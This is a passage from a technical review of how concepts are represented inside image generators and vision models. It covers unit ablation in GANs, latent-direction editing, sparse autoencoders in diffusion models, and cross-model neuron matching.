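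Patterns within each network are somewhat more informative. The GAN had more matches for parts than for whole objects, while the classifier had more for objects. Here, "parts" include the top, bottom, left and right halves of every object, so some of these units may resemble the half-dog units that You found in a contrastive network. Object units were most common at the end of the classifier's convolutional layers but in the middle of the GAN. We would expect this because a classifier turns pixels into categories, whereas a generator turns random numbers into pixels. Comparing the last layers of the two would therefore be misleading.

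Bau and colleagues then set units in the classifier to zero, without retraining it, and measured how well it could distinguish one class from all the others, with chance at 50%. For "ski resort", the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5 | 52.6 |
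| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Removing the four most important units lowered accuracy on "ski resort" to 64.0%. Results for the other classes were similar. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing all the other units lowered it by only 3.6 points. The ranking used training images and the test used different ones, so overfitting is unlikely to explain these results.

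The classifier therefore relies on a small set of units for each class. But Bau and colleagues chose these units for their effect on accuracy, not for how well they matched a concept, so the experiment doesn't directly show that the classifier relies on concept units. It does provide some indirect support, since units that were important for many classes tended to match concepts better.

In a GAN that generates churches, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units that best matched trees, which reduced the area of trees by 53.3% over 10,000 images. The buildings remained, and walls and windows appeared where trees had been. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the GAN computes more of the building than it shows. The later layers may instead fill the gap with whatever suits the surroundings, much as they adapt a new door to its building.

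Removing units from an image generator changes the image, so we can see what disappeared, what replaced it and what stayed the same. When *GAN Dissection* removed window units, for example, paintings sometimes appeared in place of the windows, which a drop in the number of window pixels would not reveal. Removing a classifier's tree units changes its class probabilities, which shows that the units matter but not what the network now represents in place of the trees.

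Looking at the generated images also shows where a unit is only partly responsible for an object. In the kitchen GAN, a threshold on one window unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window. But the unit was barely active for some images with large windows, so other units can probably draw windows too.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

The segmentation network is a supervised model, and its vocabulary is fixed, like Broden's. On labelled photographs, its mean IoU is only 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, and it does worse on unrealistic images. In an older bedroom GAN, it gave units labels such as "sky" and "building", and Bau and colleagues had to exclude units associated with unrealistic pictures to remove those labels.

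The same network helps to choose the units and measures the effect of changing them. An intervention that turned trees into something the network couldn't recognise would therefore count as removing them. That probably doesn't explain the main results, because Bau and colleagues report that the pictures looked about as realistic without the tree units. Asking people which objects had disappeared would be a better check.

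Training on one type of scene may have made object units more likely. The GANs received no labels, but each was trained on photographs that people had already sorted into a category, such as churches or kitchens. A church generator needs to draw doors and trees but not ovens. A generator trained on many types of scene might have to share its units among more concepts, and this superposition would make single units harder to interpret. These studies also lack a rotation test like the one for classifiers, so they don't establish that a GAN's units match objects better than random directions in the same layer.

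### StyleGAN and latent directions

Later studies often looked for directions in the latent code instead of units in a layer. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, generated 500,000 faces and used a classifier to score each for attributes such as age, smiling and glasses. For each attribute, they looked for a flat boundary in the latent space that separates codes for faces with the attribute from codes for faces without it. If n is the direction at right angles to this boundary, with length one, the edit is

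z_new = z + αn

A positive α strengthens the attribute and a negative one weakens it. The directions for two attributes may overlap, so adding glasses might also make the face look older. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues replace the first direction n₁ with

n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

which is at right angles to the second direction, n₂. For example, if glasses have the direction (1, 0) and age has (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.6 and the new direction is (0.64, −0.48). Moving one step along it raises the glasses score by 0.64 times as much as before and leaves the age score unchanged, assuming that both scores are linear in the code.

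StyleGAN feeds a transformed version of the latent code into every layer, so researchers can also change the code at only some layers. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) did this with a 14-layer StyleGAN in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*. The first two layers mainly affected the room's layout, the next four its objects, the next six attributes such as lighting, and the last two its colours. These results add to those of *GAN Dissection*, which focused on objects, parts and materials and provided little information about layout.

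The model was trained on bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms together, which partly addresses the concern about single scene types. When Yang and colleagues changed living rooms into bedrooms, sofas became beds or pillows, while a lamp could stay where it was. The three kinds of room are similar, though, and the scores again came from classifiers trained on human labels.

*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) studied a different kind of single unit. In StyleGAN2, each channel has a style parameter, a number that controls how strongly the channel contributes across the whole image. Wu and colleagues looked for parameters that consistently affected one region of the image, such as the hair. They found 1,871 among 6,048 in a face generator (31%), 913 among 5,952 for cars (15%) and 421 among 5,376 for bedrooms (8%). These generators were all trained with the same method,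 so the large differences between them are another reason not to draw conclusions about objectives from a single GAN.

Some of these parameters gave considerably finer control than in *GAN Dissection*, which had used sets of 20 units to add or remove whole objects. For ears, separate parameters changed the shape, the visibility and whether there was an earring. But single parameters didn't control everything people can name. Of 26 facial attributes, 16 had at least one parameter that controlled them individually, and grey hair had exactly one. The other ten, including "young" and "chubby", had none.

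Wu and colleagues also provide a partial substitute for the missing rotation test. StyleGAN2 computes each layer's style parameters from an intermediate code using a linear formula plus a constant, so they contain no information that the code lacks. Yet single style parameters matched single attributes much better than single entries of the code did. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how exclusively each number captures one attribute, the style parameters scored 0.75 and the code scored 0.54. The style parameters may have scored higher because there are many more of them. But in a second comparison, they also scored higher (0.63 to 0.54) than a version of the code with a separate copy for each layer, which has slightly more numbers than they do. This suggests that single channels in this generator match attributes better than mixtures of channels would, as in the classifiers that Bau and colleagues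 rotated.

Objects can be easy to read from a generator's activations even if no single unit represents them. In *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Xu and Zheng (2021) trained a linear model to predict each pixel's label from the combined activations of all the internal layers at that pixel. For StyleGAN2 faces, its mean IoU with the labels from a segmentation network was 79.7%, compared with 81.0% for the best nonlinear model they tried. Training on only 16 labelled images gave 70.2%. The later *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning* (2022) also reports that linear classifiers can separate object classes in GANs. These results don't show whether single units represent objects.

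More recent work applies sparse autoencoders to diffusion models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses the autoencoders' features to steer generated images. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) use such features to edit images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 without changing the prompt.

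## Where and when do concepts appear in diffusion models?

In the most-studied diffusion models, the layout of a picture forms in the earliest steps of generation. The style can still change in the middle steps, and by the end only fine texture changes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that generate pictures from captions, so some of the concepts that researchers find inside these models may come from the captions.

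### One network, many noise levels

A classifier processes an image once, while a diffusion model runs the same network many times, often 50, as it gradually removes noise. A feature's activity can therefore vary across steps as well as across the image. For example, a feature may fire at step 5 in the region where a dog will appear, but not at step 45, when the dog is clearly visible.

Most of the studies use Stable Diffusion, a family of open text-to-image models. Versions up to SDXL use a U-Net, a network that shrinks its grid of representations to a small bottleneck and then enlarges it again. Cross-attention in several of the network's blocks brings in information from the caption.

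As *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) describes, these models usually run the U-Net twice per step, once with the caption and once without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

output = n(empty) + w [n(caption) − n(empty)]

Here n is the network's estimate of the noise and w is typically about 7.5. This weighting affects any experiment that switches features on. Suppose adding a feature shifts the network's estimate by δ. Adding it in both runs shifts the combined estimate by only δ. Adding it only in the captioned run shifts the combined estimate by 7.5δ, and also subtracting it in the empty run raises the shift to 14δ. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, observed this with a feature for tiger stripes. Adding the feature in both runs had no visible effect, even at double strength. Adding it only in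 the captioned run worked, and also subtracting it in the empty run worked best. An intervention on a meaningful feature can therefore fail because of how the sampler combines the runs.

### The bottleneck and depth

Researchers first looked for directions in the U-Net's bottleneck, which Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) called "h-space" in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*. They found directions that changed one attribute of the generated picture, for example by adding a smile, and the same direction worked at many denoising steps. The networks were trained on pictures without captions, but Kwon and colleagues used CLIP to find directions that matched a written description.

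Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, trained linear probes to predict scene depth from Stable Diffusion's activations. The probes worked even at early steps, when a person would see little but noise. Changing the activations along the probe's direction also changed the picture, so the network appears to use this information. Later studies used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which don't require choosing a property in advance.

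### One dictionary or many?

A diffusion model's activations differ a lot between blocks and change as the noise clears, which makes it hard to train a single SAE dictionary on all of them. If one block's activations are ten times as large as another's, the same proportional error produces a hundred times the squared error, so training will mostly reduce error in the larger block. Training a separate dictionary for each block and step avoids these problems, but entry 1,000 in one dictionary then has no particular connection to entry 1,000 in the next, so researchers can't directly follow a feature across steps.

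In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate dictionaries for three blocks of Stable Diffusion v1.4, for the first, middle and last steps, and for runs with and without a caption. Surkov and colleagues avoided differences between steps by studying SDXL Turbo, which can generate a picture in a single step. Their dictionaries still explained a large share of the variance at every step when applied to the ordinary SDXL, which takes many steps.

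Other methods combine the steps. *SAeUron* (2025) trains one SAE on activations from all the steps without giving it the step number. Huang and colleagues designed TIDE for diffusion transformers, which have no U-Net. It rescales and shifts the SAE's input by an amount that depends on the step, as Lei and Yao explain in *SharedSAE* (2026).

Lei and Yao themselves trained one dictionary for four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL 1.0. Leaving out the constant offsets, their encoder is

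z = TopK(ReLU(W A_b(x/σ_b) + φ(t) + ψ(b, t)))

The input x is the change that block b makes to the network's main stream of activations at one location. Dividing by σ_b, the typical scale of the block's changes, keeps blocks that make large changes from dominating. A_b is a small learned adjustment for each block, φ corrects for the step t, and ψ further corrects for each combination of block and step. Training keeps ψ small. The code z keeps the 20 highest scores. Removing A_b reduced the effective number of independent directions in the dictionary from 433 to 187, so many features had become near-copies of one another.

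The shared dictionary explains about 60% of the variance, compared with about 51% for separate dictionaries of the kind Surkov and colleagues trained. This doesn't show that sharing is better, because the separate dictionaries were tested in a single step. The features Lei and Yao picked out for a concept also depended on the random noise that started each picture. Two lists of ten features for the same concept, from different starting noise, typically had about seven features in common, compared with between eight and nine for the separate dictionaries.

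*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained 150 SAEs on five layers of two diffusion transformers that generate in one step, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance in its layer but used only 1.5% of its features over the last 256,000 patches of training. In a sample of its features, only 0.5% fired in at least 64 different pictures. A few very strong directions may account for most of the variance in that layer, which would let an SAE reconstruct the activations well without finding many concepts. SAEs generally used more features when the activations were centred before training.

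| Study | Model | Where and when | Features per dictionary | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surkov and colleagues | SDXL Turbo | Four blocks, one step | 5,120 | Moving features between pictures |
| Tinaz and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Three blocks, three of 50 steps | 5,120 | Predicting and changing layout, changing style |
| Lei and Yao | SDXL 1.0 | Four blocks and 50 steps together | 10,240 | Removing concepts |
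| Xu and colleagues | SANA-Sprint, Nitro-1-PixArt | Five layers, one step | Over 12,000 usable in some | Matching features to text, changing one attribute |

These tests measure concept alignment or control over the output, so they leave human interpretability open.

### From the first step to the last

Tinaz and colleagues named their features by generating images from 40,000 prompts and using existing recognition models to outline and name the objects in them. They gave a feature an object's name if the feature's active region overlapped the object's region with an IoU above 0.5. With these names, they could predict where each object in a new prompt would appear, using only the features active at a given step.

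At the first step, the predictions from the bottleneck had a mean IoU of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished picture, although the network's estimate of that picture showed nothing recognisable yet. A guess that ignored the activations would also score above zero, because objects tend to be near the middle of a picture, so the 0.26 would be more informative if compared with such a baseline. Accuracy rose until about the middle of the process and then levelled off.

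In one example, the predicted region covers a whole church at the middle step. At the last step, it has nearly the same outline but leaves out the doors and windows, which by then probably have more specific features of their own. Across the whole dictionary, the average similarity between the names given to different features also fell, from 0.43 at the first step to 0.34 at the last.

Following individual features through the shared dictionary shows that SDXL represents a concept such as "horse" with a set of features that changes during generation. Some of the features most specific to horses fire at early steps in a block of the shrinking half and then fade, while others in a late block of the enlarging half become stronger. Lei and Yao found the same pattern for trains, benches and airplanes. In the shrinking-half block, the overlap between a concept's five leading features at a given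 step and those at the first step fell from 0.75 to 0.49 during generation.

This could still be consistent with the finding by Surkov and colleagues that the active features soon settle and change little from one step to the next. They compared neighbouring steps, and many small changes can add up to a large one over 50 steps. They also compared all the features, most of which may have little to do with the main object.

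### When can composition, objects and style be changed?

Tinaz and colleagues tested whether the features affect the picture by trying to move objects and change the style. To move a dog, for example, they strengthened all the features named "dog" in one quarter of the picture and weakened them elsewhere. To change the style, they added one feature everywhere, such as one that fired mostly on cartoons. They made these edits at the bottleneck during the early, middle or final part of generation. The second column of the table gives the share of objects that ended up in the intended quarter, where chance is 25%. The third gives the share of style edits that made the picture more similar to the target style, as measured by CLIP. The last gives LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, for the style edits.

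| Stage | Object in intended quarter (%) | Style closer to target (%) | Change in the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 69 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35 | 93 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23 | 78 | 0.114 |

Early in generation, edits can move an object but can't control the style, because editing the style features changes the composition instead. In the middle, editing the style features changes the style, and the layout stays in place. One attempt to put a book in the top-left quarter turned a teacup there into a book and left the original large book where it was, so single objects can still change at this stage if the new object fits the existing shape. At the end, both kinds of edit change little more than texture.

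The order is plausible, but the figures support it less strongly than they appear to. A style edit counts as a success if it increases similarity to the target at all, so edits with no real effect could succeed about half the time. That would explain how the final stage reaches 78% with hardly any visible change. The edits also differed in strength. For moving objects, the setting was 4,000 in the early stage but 400 in the middle, though a higher setting in the middle stage might not have helped, because those edits already distorted the pictures. Each step also has its own dictionary, so Tinaz and colleagues chose the early style features by how similar their names were to those of the middle-stage features. These names refer to objects and describe style poorly, so the search might have missed early style features.

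Other results support the idea that diffusion models settle layout early. When Lei and Yao suppressed the features for a horse or a motorcycle, something else, such as a person, often replaced it and tended to keep its shape or position. Removing a green truck left some green in the background. Styles were harder to remove than objects. Suppressing 50 features per block instead of 10 further weakened styles such as cyberpunk and watercolour but didn't eliminate them, probably because a style involves light, colour and texture across the whole picture.

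A similar order appears across the blocks of a one-step model. Surkov and colleagues switched off individual blocks of SDXL Turbo. Removing one block in the shrinking half changed the whole composition, including the size and orientation of objects. A block after the bottleneck seemed to add local detail, and the next one added most of the colour and texture. In ordinary SDXL, features from this last block also start to take effect at later steps than features from the composition block. The GANs in the previous section had a similar order, with objects in the middle layers and colours near the end.

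They then measured these roles with 296 pairs of pictures whose prompts differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". For each pair, they selected the features that differed most between the two pictures and transferred them from one to the other. The detail block contributed most of the features for changing objects, and the last block contributed most of those for changing colour, material, background and style. The composition block contributed few, but this may be due to the experiment's design. Both pictures in a pair started from the same noise and had nearly the same prompt, so they often shared a composition, and the method did not select features that were equally active in both.

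The bottleneck block had little effect in these tests, and Surkov and colleagues could not say clearly what it does. This is surprising given the work on h-space and the success of Tinaz and colleagues at the bottleneck of an older model. How much a particular part of the network matters may therefore depend more on the architecture than on the denoising objective.

Some compositional features do not correspond to any object. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), one feature responds to pictures arranged along a diagonal from top left to bottom right. The pictures that activate it most share no object or texture, and synthetic images optimised to activate it show strokes along the same diagonal at several steps. A person can easily describe this feature, but a procedure that names features using outlined objects would miss it.

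### Do the captions supply the concepts?

A text-to-image model receives the word "church" before it generates an image of one. Features in its image network that match churches might therefore reflect the caption rather than what the model learned from removing noise.

The empty run is a partial test. At the first step, it has received only noise, so nothing in it can depend on the prompt, yet Tinaz and colleagues could predict the coarse layout from its features. The noise itself probably influences where the main objects will go, and the network can detect this without a caption. Its features can't yet show that the object will be a church. Predictions from the empty run were less accurate than those from the captioned run throughout, as one would expect if captions add information about what the objects are.

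The test is much weaker after the first step, because the run without a caption then works on a picture that the caption has already shaped. The network was also trained on millions of captioned pictures, and leaving out the caption during generation doesn't undo what it learned from them.

Models trained without captions are better evidence of whether concepts depend on text. Kwon and colleagues' h-space directions and the object units in GANs show that a generator can develop directions for nameable things without training on text. But these models were mostly trained on narrow collections, such as faces or churches, and people or CLIP helped to find the directions. No published study seems to compare the features of the same diffusion model trained on the same pictures with captions, with class labels and with neither. It is reasonable to think that captions are unnecessary for some concepts,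 but we can't yet say how many of the features in Stable Diffusion would exist without them.

Some edits to generated images change the text representation rather than the image network's features, so they aren't evidence about those features. El Harzli and colleagues changed characters' hair from brown to blond in Stable Diffusion 3.5 by altering the prompt embedding, which is the text encoder's output. The change worked in all of the more than 50 pictures they inspected. This shows that hair colour is easy to isolate in the text representation, since the image network only had to generate pictures from the altered embedding.

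The same issue affects ConceptAttention, a method for diffusion transformers by Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025). In these models, image patches and prompt words pass through the same attention layers. ConceptAttention adds further words, such as "cat" and "sky", which receive information from the image without influencing it, and then compares each patch with each added word. This produces a sharper map of where the cat is than earlier methods obtained from cross-attention. The patch representations must therefore distinguish objects well, in a form that can be matched to words. This is evidence that the concepts can be decoded, much like the evidence from a probe whose directions come from the text side of the model. It does not show that the network has a separate feature for cats, or that it would represent cats the same way without text.

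### Does successful steering identify a concept?

A successful edit shows that a feature can produce the intended change in that picture, but the feature may have other effects too. Suppose a feature adds both cows and grass. Strengthening it in a picture of a meadow would add cows but barely change the grass, so it would look like a cow feature. Its effect on grass would become clear only in another setting, such as a street.

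Lei and Yao found a feature at the bottleneck that was among the ten most important for "horse", "cat" and "dog", and that fired on the animal's body whatever the species. Suppressing it can help to remove a horse, but it seems to represent four-legged bodies in general. In another test, suppressing features reduced the number of pictures in which a detector found nudity or exposed body parts from 139 to 1. That may be useful for safety, but the count alone doesn't show what each suppressed feature represents.

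A direction does not need to come from an SAE to edit images effectively. Surkov and colleagues compared their SAE features with individual neurons and with a simple baseline that transfers the whole difference in activations between two pictures. SAE features gave better edits than neurons in every category except deleting objects, which supports the idea that they are better units of analysis. But the baseline was also highly effective, and transferring more and more SAE features came close to reproducing it. The whole difference mixes everything that distinguishes the two pictures, so it can't represent a single concept.

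Xu and colleagues therefore study what activates a feature separately from how it changes the picture. To describe a feature, they average SigLIP 2's representations of the 64 patches that activate it most. They then select the feature whose average best matches a written query such as "red dress". Because the best match is often a feature for dresses in general, they also try subtracting the representation of "dress" from that of "red dress", which leaves mostly the colour. Finally, they add the selected feature's direction inside the outline of the dress and measure what changes inside and outside that outline.

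Across 1,000 cases, the subtraction led to larger changes towards the target for every dictionary. With the best dictionary, a single feature achieved 86% of the gain from transferring the whole difference in activations. This estimate is favourable because the best strength for each case was chosen using the same score that is reported, and that score also comes from SigLIP 2. The better-matched features did not consistently leave the rest of the picture more intact. For one feature, doubling the strength produced no further gain inside the target region but nearly doubled the change outside it. Adding a feature may therefore change more than what the patches that activate it have in common.

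### What does alignment with DINOv2 imply?

Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) tested the quality of a generator's features in another way in *Representation Alignment for Generation*. Their method, REPA, adds a term to the training loss of a diffusion transformer. This term rewards the network when its internal representation of a noisy picture, after a small learned transformation, resembles DINOv2's representation of the clean picture. With this term, the network learns much faster to generate good pictures.

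The result suggests that features like DINOv2's help remove noise, and that the denoising loss alone produces them slowly or incompletely. DINOv2's features did poorly in the experiment by Colin and colleagues, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary diffusion model's features are harder for people to understand. REPA also complicates later comparisons, because a generator trained with it has two objectives and researchers can't attribute its features to denoising alone.

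### Is there a common scale?

No published study seems to score the interpretability of internal features in both a diffusion model and a classifier or self-supervised model on the same scale, though the literature is growing quickly and one may exist. The closest precedent is Bau and colleagues' 2020 comparison of one GAN with one scene classifier.

The existing scores can't be compared directly because the methods use different thresholds for when a feature fires. Tinaz and colleagues count a feature as firing wherever it exceeds a tenth of its normalised range, so it can cover an entire object, whereas Network Dissection lets each unit fire on only a very small part of the image collection. Tinaz and colleagues also required an IoU of 0.5 before naming a feature, far above Network Dissection's cut-off, but given the different firing thresholds, this doesn't mean the diffusion features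 are better.

The same formula can give incomparable results when it relies on each model's own representations. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a score for the similarity of clips that activate the same feature. VideoMAE, a masked reconstruction model, scored about 0.97, and DINOv2 scored between 0.32 and 0.37. But each model's own representations determined which clips counted as similar. A model that represents nearly all clips as alike would score highly with almost any features, so the gap may have little to do with interpretability.

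Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, did use one scale for several generators. They trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2, then compared how active each feature was on real photographs and on pictures generated from the same captions:

score = σ(average on generated pictures − average on photographs)

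The function σ turns the difference in activity into a number between 0 and 1, so equal activity gives 0.5. Scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 mark concepts that a generator produces far too rarely or too often. The four generators, among them Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt, tended to leave out concepts such as bird feeders and the white space on documents, and to overproduce palm trees and wooden backgrounds. Bohacek and colleagues treat each generator as a black box and examine only its output, so a model that never produces bird feeders might still have a feature for them.

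Comparing a diffusion model directly with a classifier would also require choosing a step. A classifier has one set of activations per layer for each photograph, but a diffusion model has a different set for each amount of noise added. Reporting only the best of 50 steps would give the diffusion model 50 chances to score well, while a step chosen in advance might not be the one where its features are clearest.

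## Which concepts are shared across objectives, and which belong to one?

Networks trained with very different objectives share some concepts. Researchers have found units and features for colours, outlines and parts of objects that respond to the same regions of the same pictures in classifiers, self-supervised models, language-supervised models and GANs. Other features seem to belong to one model, such as those for perspective in DINOv2 and for printed words in SigLIP. It is much harder to say how much the models share, because most methods look mainly for what models have in common, and some are trained to find it.

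### Units that match across eight models

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues looked for single units that behave alike across eight image models. Five take an image as input: a ResNet-50 classifier, two DINO networks (a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer), MAE and CLIP. The other three, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, are GANs. The method needs no labels, so it can find concepts missing from a labelled dataset such as Broden.

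As in *GAN Dissection*, the comparison uses pictures that the GAN generates itself. Dravid and colleagues generated 1,600 pictures, recorded the activation maps of all the GAN's units, and then ran the same pictures through one of the other models. For each pair of units, they enlarged the smaller map to the size of the larger one and calculated the correlation over all pictures and locations:

r = average of (a − ā)(b − b̄) / (σ_a σ_b)

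Here a and b are the two units' activations at one location in one picture, ā and b̄ are their averages over the whole collection, and σ_a and σ_b are their standard deviations. r depends on the pattern of firing but not its scale, so if one unit takes the values 0, 0, 1 and 3 at four locations and the other takes 0, 0, 10 and 30, r is 1.

Two units from different models count as a match if each is among the five units in its own model that correlate best with the other. Suppose a GAN unit for door handles correlates best with a DINO unit for doors. Many other GAN units probably correlate better with that DINO unit, so the pair doesn't count as a match. But the rule sets no minimum for r, so a weakly correlated pair can match if neither unit has a better partner.

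Dravid and colleagues looked for concepts common to several models by keeping the GAN units that had a matching unit in every other model, then merging those that behaved alike within the GAN. This typically left around 50 concepts. For pictures of the ImageNet class "tench", a fish, the concepts include the fish itself and the head, hand and shirt of the person holding it, as well as outlines, shading and skin tone.

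Fifty concepts is few, given that a single layer of MAE has about 3,000 such units. Each concept can cover several units, and a match in every model is a strict requirement, but most units evidently have no counterpart that meets it. The search also relies on the GAN, so it misses any concept that DINO and MAE share but that the GAN lacks or its images don't show.

Matched units can be used to transfer information from one model to another. Dravid and colleagues took DINO's activations for a photograph of a dog and searched for a latent code that produced similar activations in the matching units of a StyleGAN2 trained on cats. StyleGAN2 then generated a cat in the dog's pose. They also used the matches to help StyleGAN-XL reproduce 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Guidance from all five models raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 13.99 to 15.42. This gain is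 modest, and it would be easier to interpret alongside the result for randomly paired units.

In other experiments, lowering the activation of one or two matched units emptied a glass of beer or removed food from a plate. Setting units directly had damaged the pictures from large GANs, so Dravid and colleagues instead searched for a new latent code that lowered the activation. A new code changes many other units too, so this is weaker evidence about the matched units than the experiments in *GAN Dissection*.

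Two units can also match without representing the concept they appear to. A unit in StyleGAN-XL and its match in DINO both seemed to respond to dogs' tongues, but in a picture of a dog with no visible tongue, both fired where the tongue would normally be. They may instead respond to what surrounds a tongue.

The main text of *Rosetta Neurons* doesn't report how many matches would occur by chance. The method failed on ordinary diffusion models. Dravid and colleagues suspect that the noisy image these models receive at each step affects the output more than any single unit does.

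### Shared units in larger models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, provide the missing baselines and also include diffusion models. They matched three families of vision transformer with diffusion transformers that generate a picture in a single step. The three families are OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), DINOv2 and Pixio (which learns by masked reconstruction), and none is a supervised classifier. The 2023 study matched its classifier only with GANs, so neither study compares a classifier's units with those of a diffusion model.

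The single step may be why the matching worked this time. Like a GAN, a one-step model goes from noise to picture in one pass, so there is no half-finished picture that influences the output alongside the units. But the new study also used 50,000 pictures instead of 1,600, which could explain the result too.

The matching rule was stricter, since two neurons matched only if each was the other's best partner. When Dravid and colleagues applied it to untrained networks, they found few matches, and the number didn't grow steadily with network size. They then shuffled one trained model's activations so that the two models' values came from unrelated places in unrelated pictures, and only about 20 to 100 matches remained. These baselines rule out the matching procedure as the main source of the matches, but some matched neurons could still respond to different things that usually occur together,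 such as a tongue and its surroundings.

Using generated pictures instead of photographs was not a serious problem either. When Dravid and colleagues matched OpenCLIP directly with DINOv2, generated pictures gave about 93% as many matches as photographs, and most of the matches were the same.

The number of matches grew with the size of the models, but more slowly than the number of neurons:

matches = c × Nᵅ

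N is the average number of neurons in the two models, c is a constant, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The vision models ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. If α is 0.6, a model with 15 times as many neurons has about 5 times as many matches, so the share of its neurons that match is about a third as large. The curves fit the data very closely, but some have few points. The DINOv2 curve has three, and a curve with two adjustable numbers will often pass close to three points. The larger diffusion models also come from different families than the smaller ones, so size isn't the only thing that changes along the longer curves.

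To explain the slow growth, Dravid and colleagues assume superposition, with a limited capacity for giving features clean neurons of their own. Let s be the strength of a feature in its best neuron relative to everything else in that neuron. If the feature ranked r in importance has a value proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1, the best allocation is

s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to rank r₀, and 0 for the rest. With β = 2 and r₀ = 100, the 10th feature has s = 99, the 50th has s = 3, and the 100th has none. If a match requires s of at least 3, there are 50 matches. Four times as many neurons would roughly double r₀, giving about 100 matches, and s for the 50th feature would rise to 15. The matching neurons therefore become both more numerous and cleaner, but they make up a smaller share of the network.

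The theory predicts an exponent of 1/β. Since β can be any number above 1, the theory would fit any exponent between 0 and 1, so measuring β separately would be a better test. The prediction that matching neurons become cleaner is easier to check. Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that activated a neuron most and asked whether they shared a single feature. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models, the share of matching neurons that passed this test rose with model size, while the share of other neurons that passed fell. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 was 79% accurate at picking out which new pictures would activate a neuron, where chance was 50%.

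This is one of the few cases where the same test scored units from a diffusion model and a self-supervised model. The matching neurons of DINOv2 and the diffusion models passed at similar rates, which we would expect because they were selected as pairs that respond alike. Pass rates for the other neurons varied between models.

DINOv3 didn't follow the pattern, because its number of matches with diffusion models didn't steadily increase with size. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps some of its internal representations similar to those from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suggest that this reorganises its neurons. If so, a change to the objective can affect how many neurons match without making the model less capable.

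The theory also implies that two models can share a concept even if none of their neurons match, because each model may mix the concept with different things. To find such concepts, researchers need to compare directions instead of neurons.

### One code for three models

A sparse autoencoder can find directions, but separately trained dictionaries have no common order, so someone still has to work out which features correspond. Thasarathan and colleagues avoid this by training one autoencoder for three models at once: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Each model has its own encoder and its own dictionary, but the 6,144 entries are common to all three. At each training step, the method picks one model i at random, turns its activations into a code z, and uses that code to reconstruct the activations a of every model with that model's dictionary D:

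loss = ‖a₁ − zD₁‖ + ‖a₂ − zD₂‖ + ‖a₃ − zD₃‖

The step then adjusts only model i's encoder and dictionary. Suppose SigLIP's encoder activates entry 1,000 when the picture shows a dog's face. The loss stays low only if entry 1,000 of DINOv2's dictionary is a direction that DINOv2 uses for the same picture. Over many steps, this pushes each entry towards one meaning in all three models. The most important entries include the colours yellow and blue, thin wiry objects, bolts, dogs' faces without the eyes, and the faces of animals in a group.

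Thasarathan and colleagues then measured how evenly each entry is used. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three models' shares of all the times the entry fires, its firing entropy is

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

An entry that fires equally often in all three models has an entropy of 1, and one that fires in only one model has an entropy of 0. If an entry's firings are split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 across the models, its entropy is 0.82. An entry that fires equally often in two models and never in the third has an entropy of log 2 / log 3, or 0.63.

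The results peak near 1, with more than 1,000 entries, and again around 0.6, close to the value for an entry that two models share. Very few entries are below 0.2, so features that belong to only one model are rare by this measure.

But entropy compares only how often an entry fires in each model, not on which inputs. An entry that fired on dogs in DINOv2 and equally often on lorries in SigLIP would look evenly shared between them. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore measured co-firing, the proportion of an entry's firings in one model that occur on patches where it fires in all three. Among the hundred or so most important entries, this was between 50% and 80%. The table gives the overall figures and two comparisons with ordinary autoencoders trained on each model separately.

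| Model | Co-firing | Entries also found by a separate autoencoder | Average similarity to it, 1,000 entries that co-fire most |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.266 | 26% | 0.65 |
| SigLIP | 0.344 | 23% | 0.40 |
| Supervised transformer | 0.326 | 38% | 0.52 |

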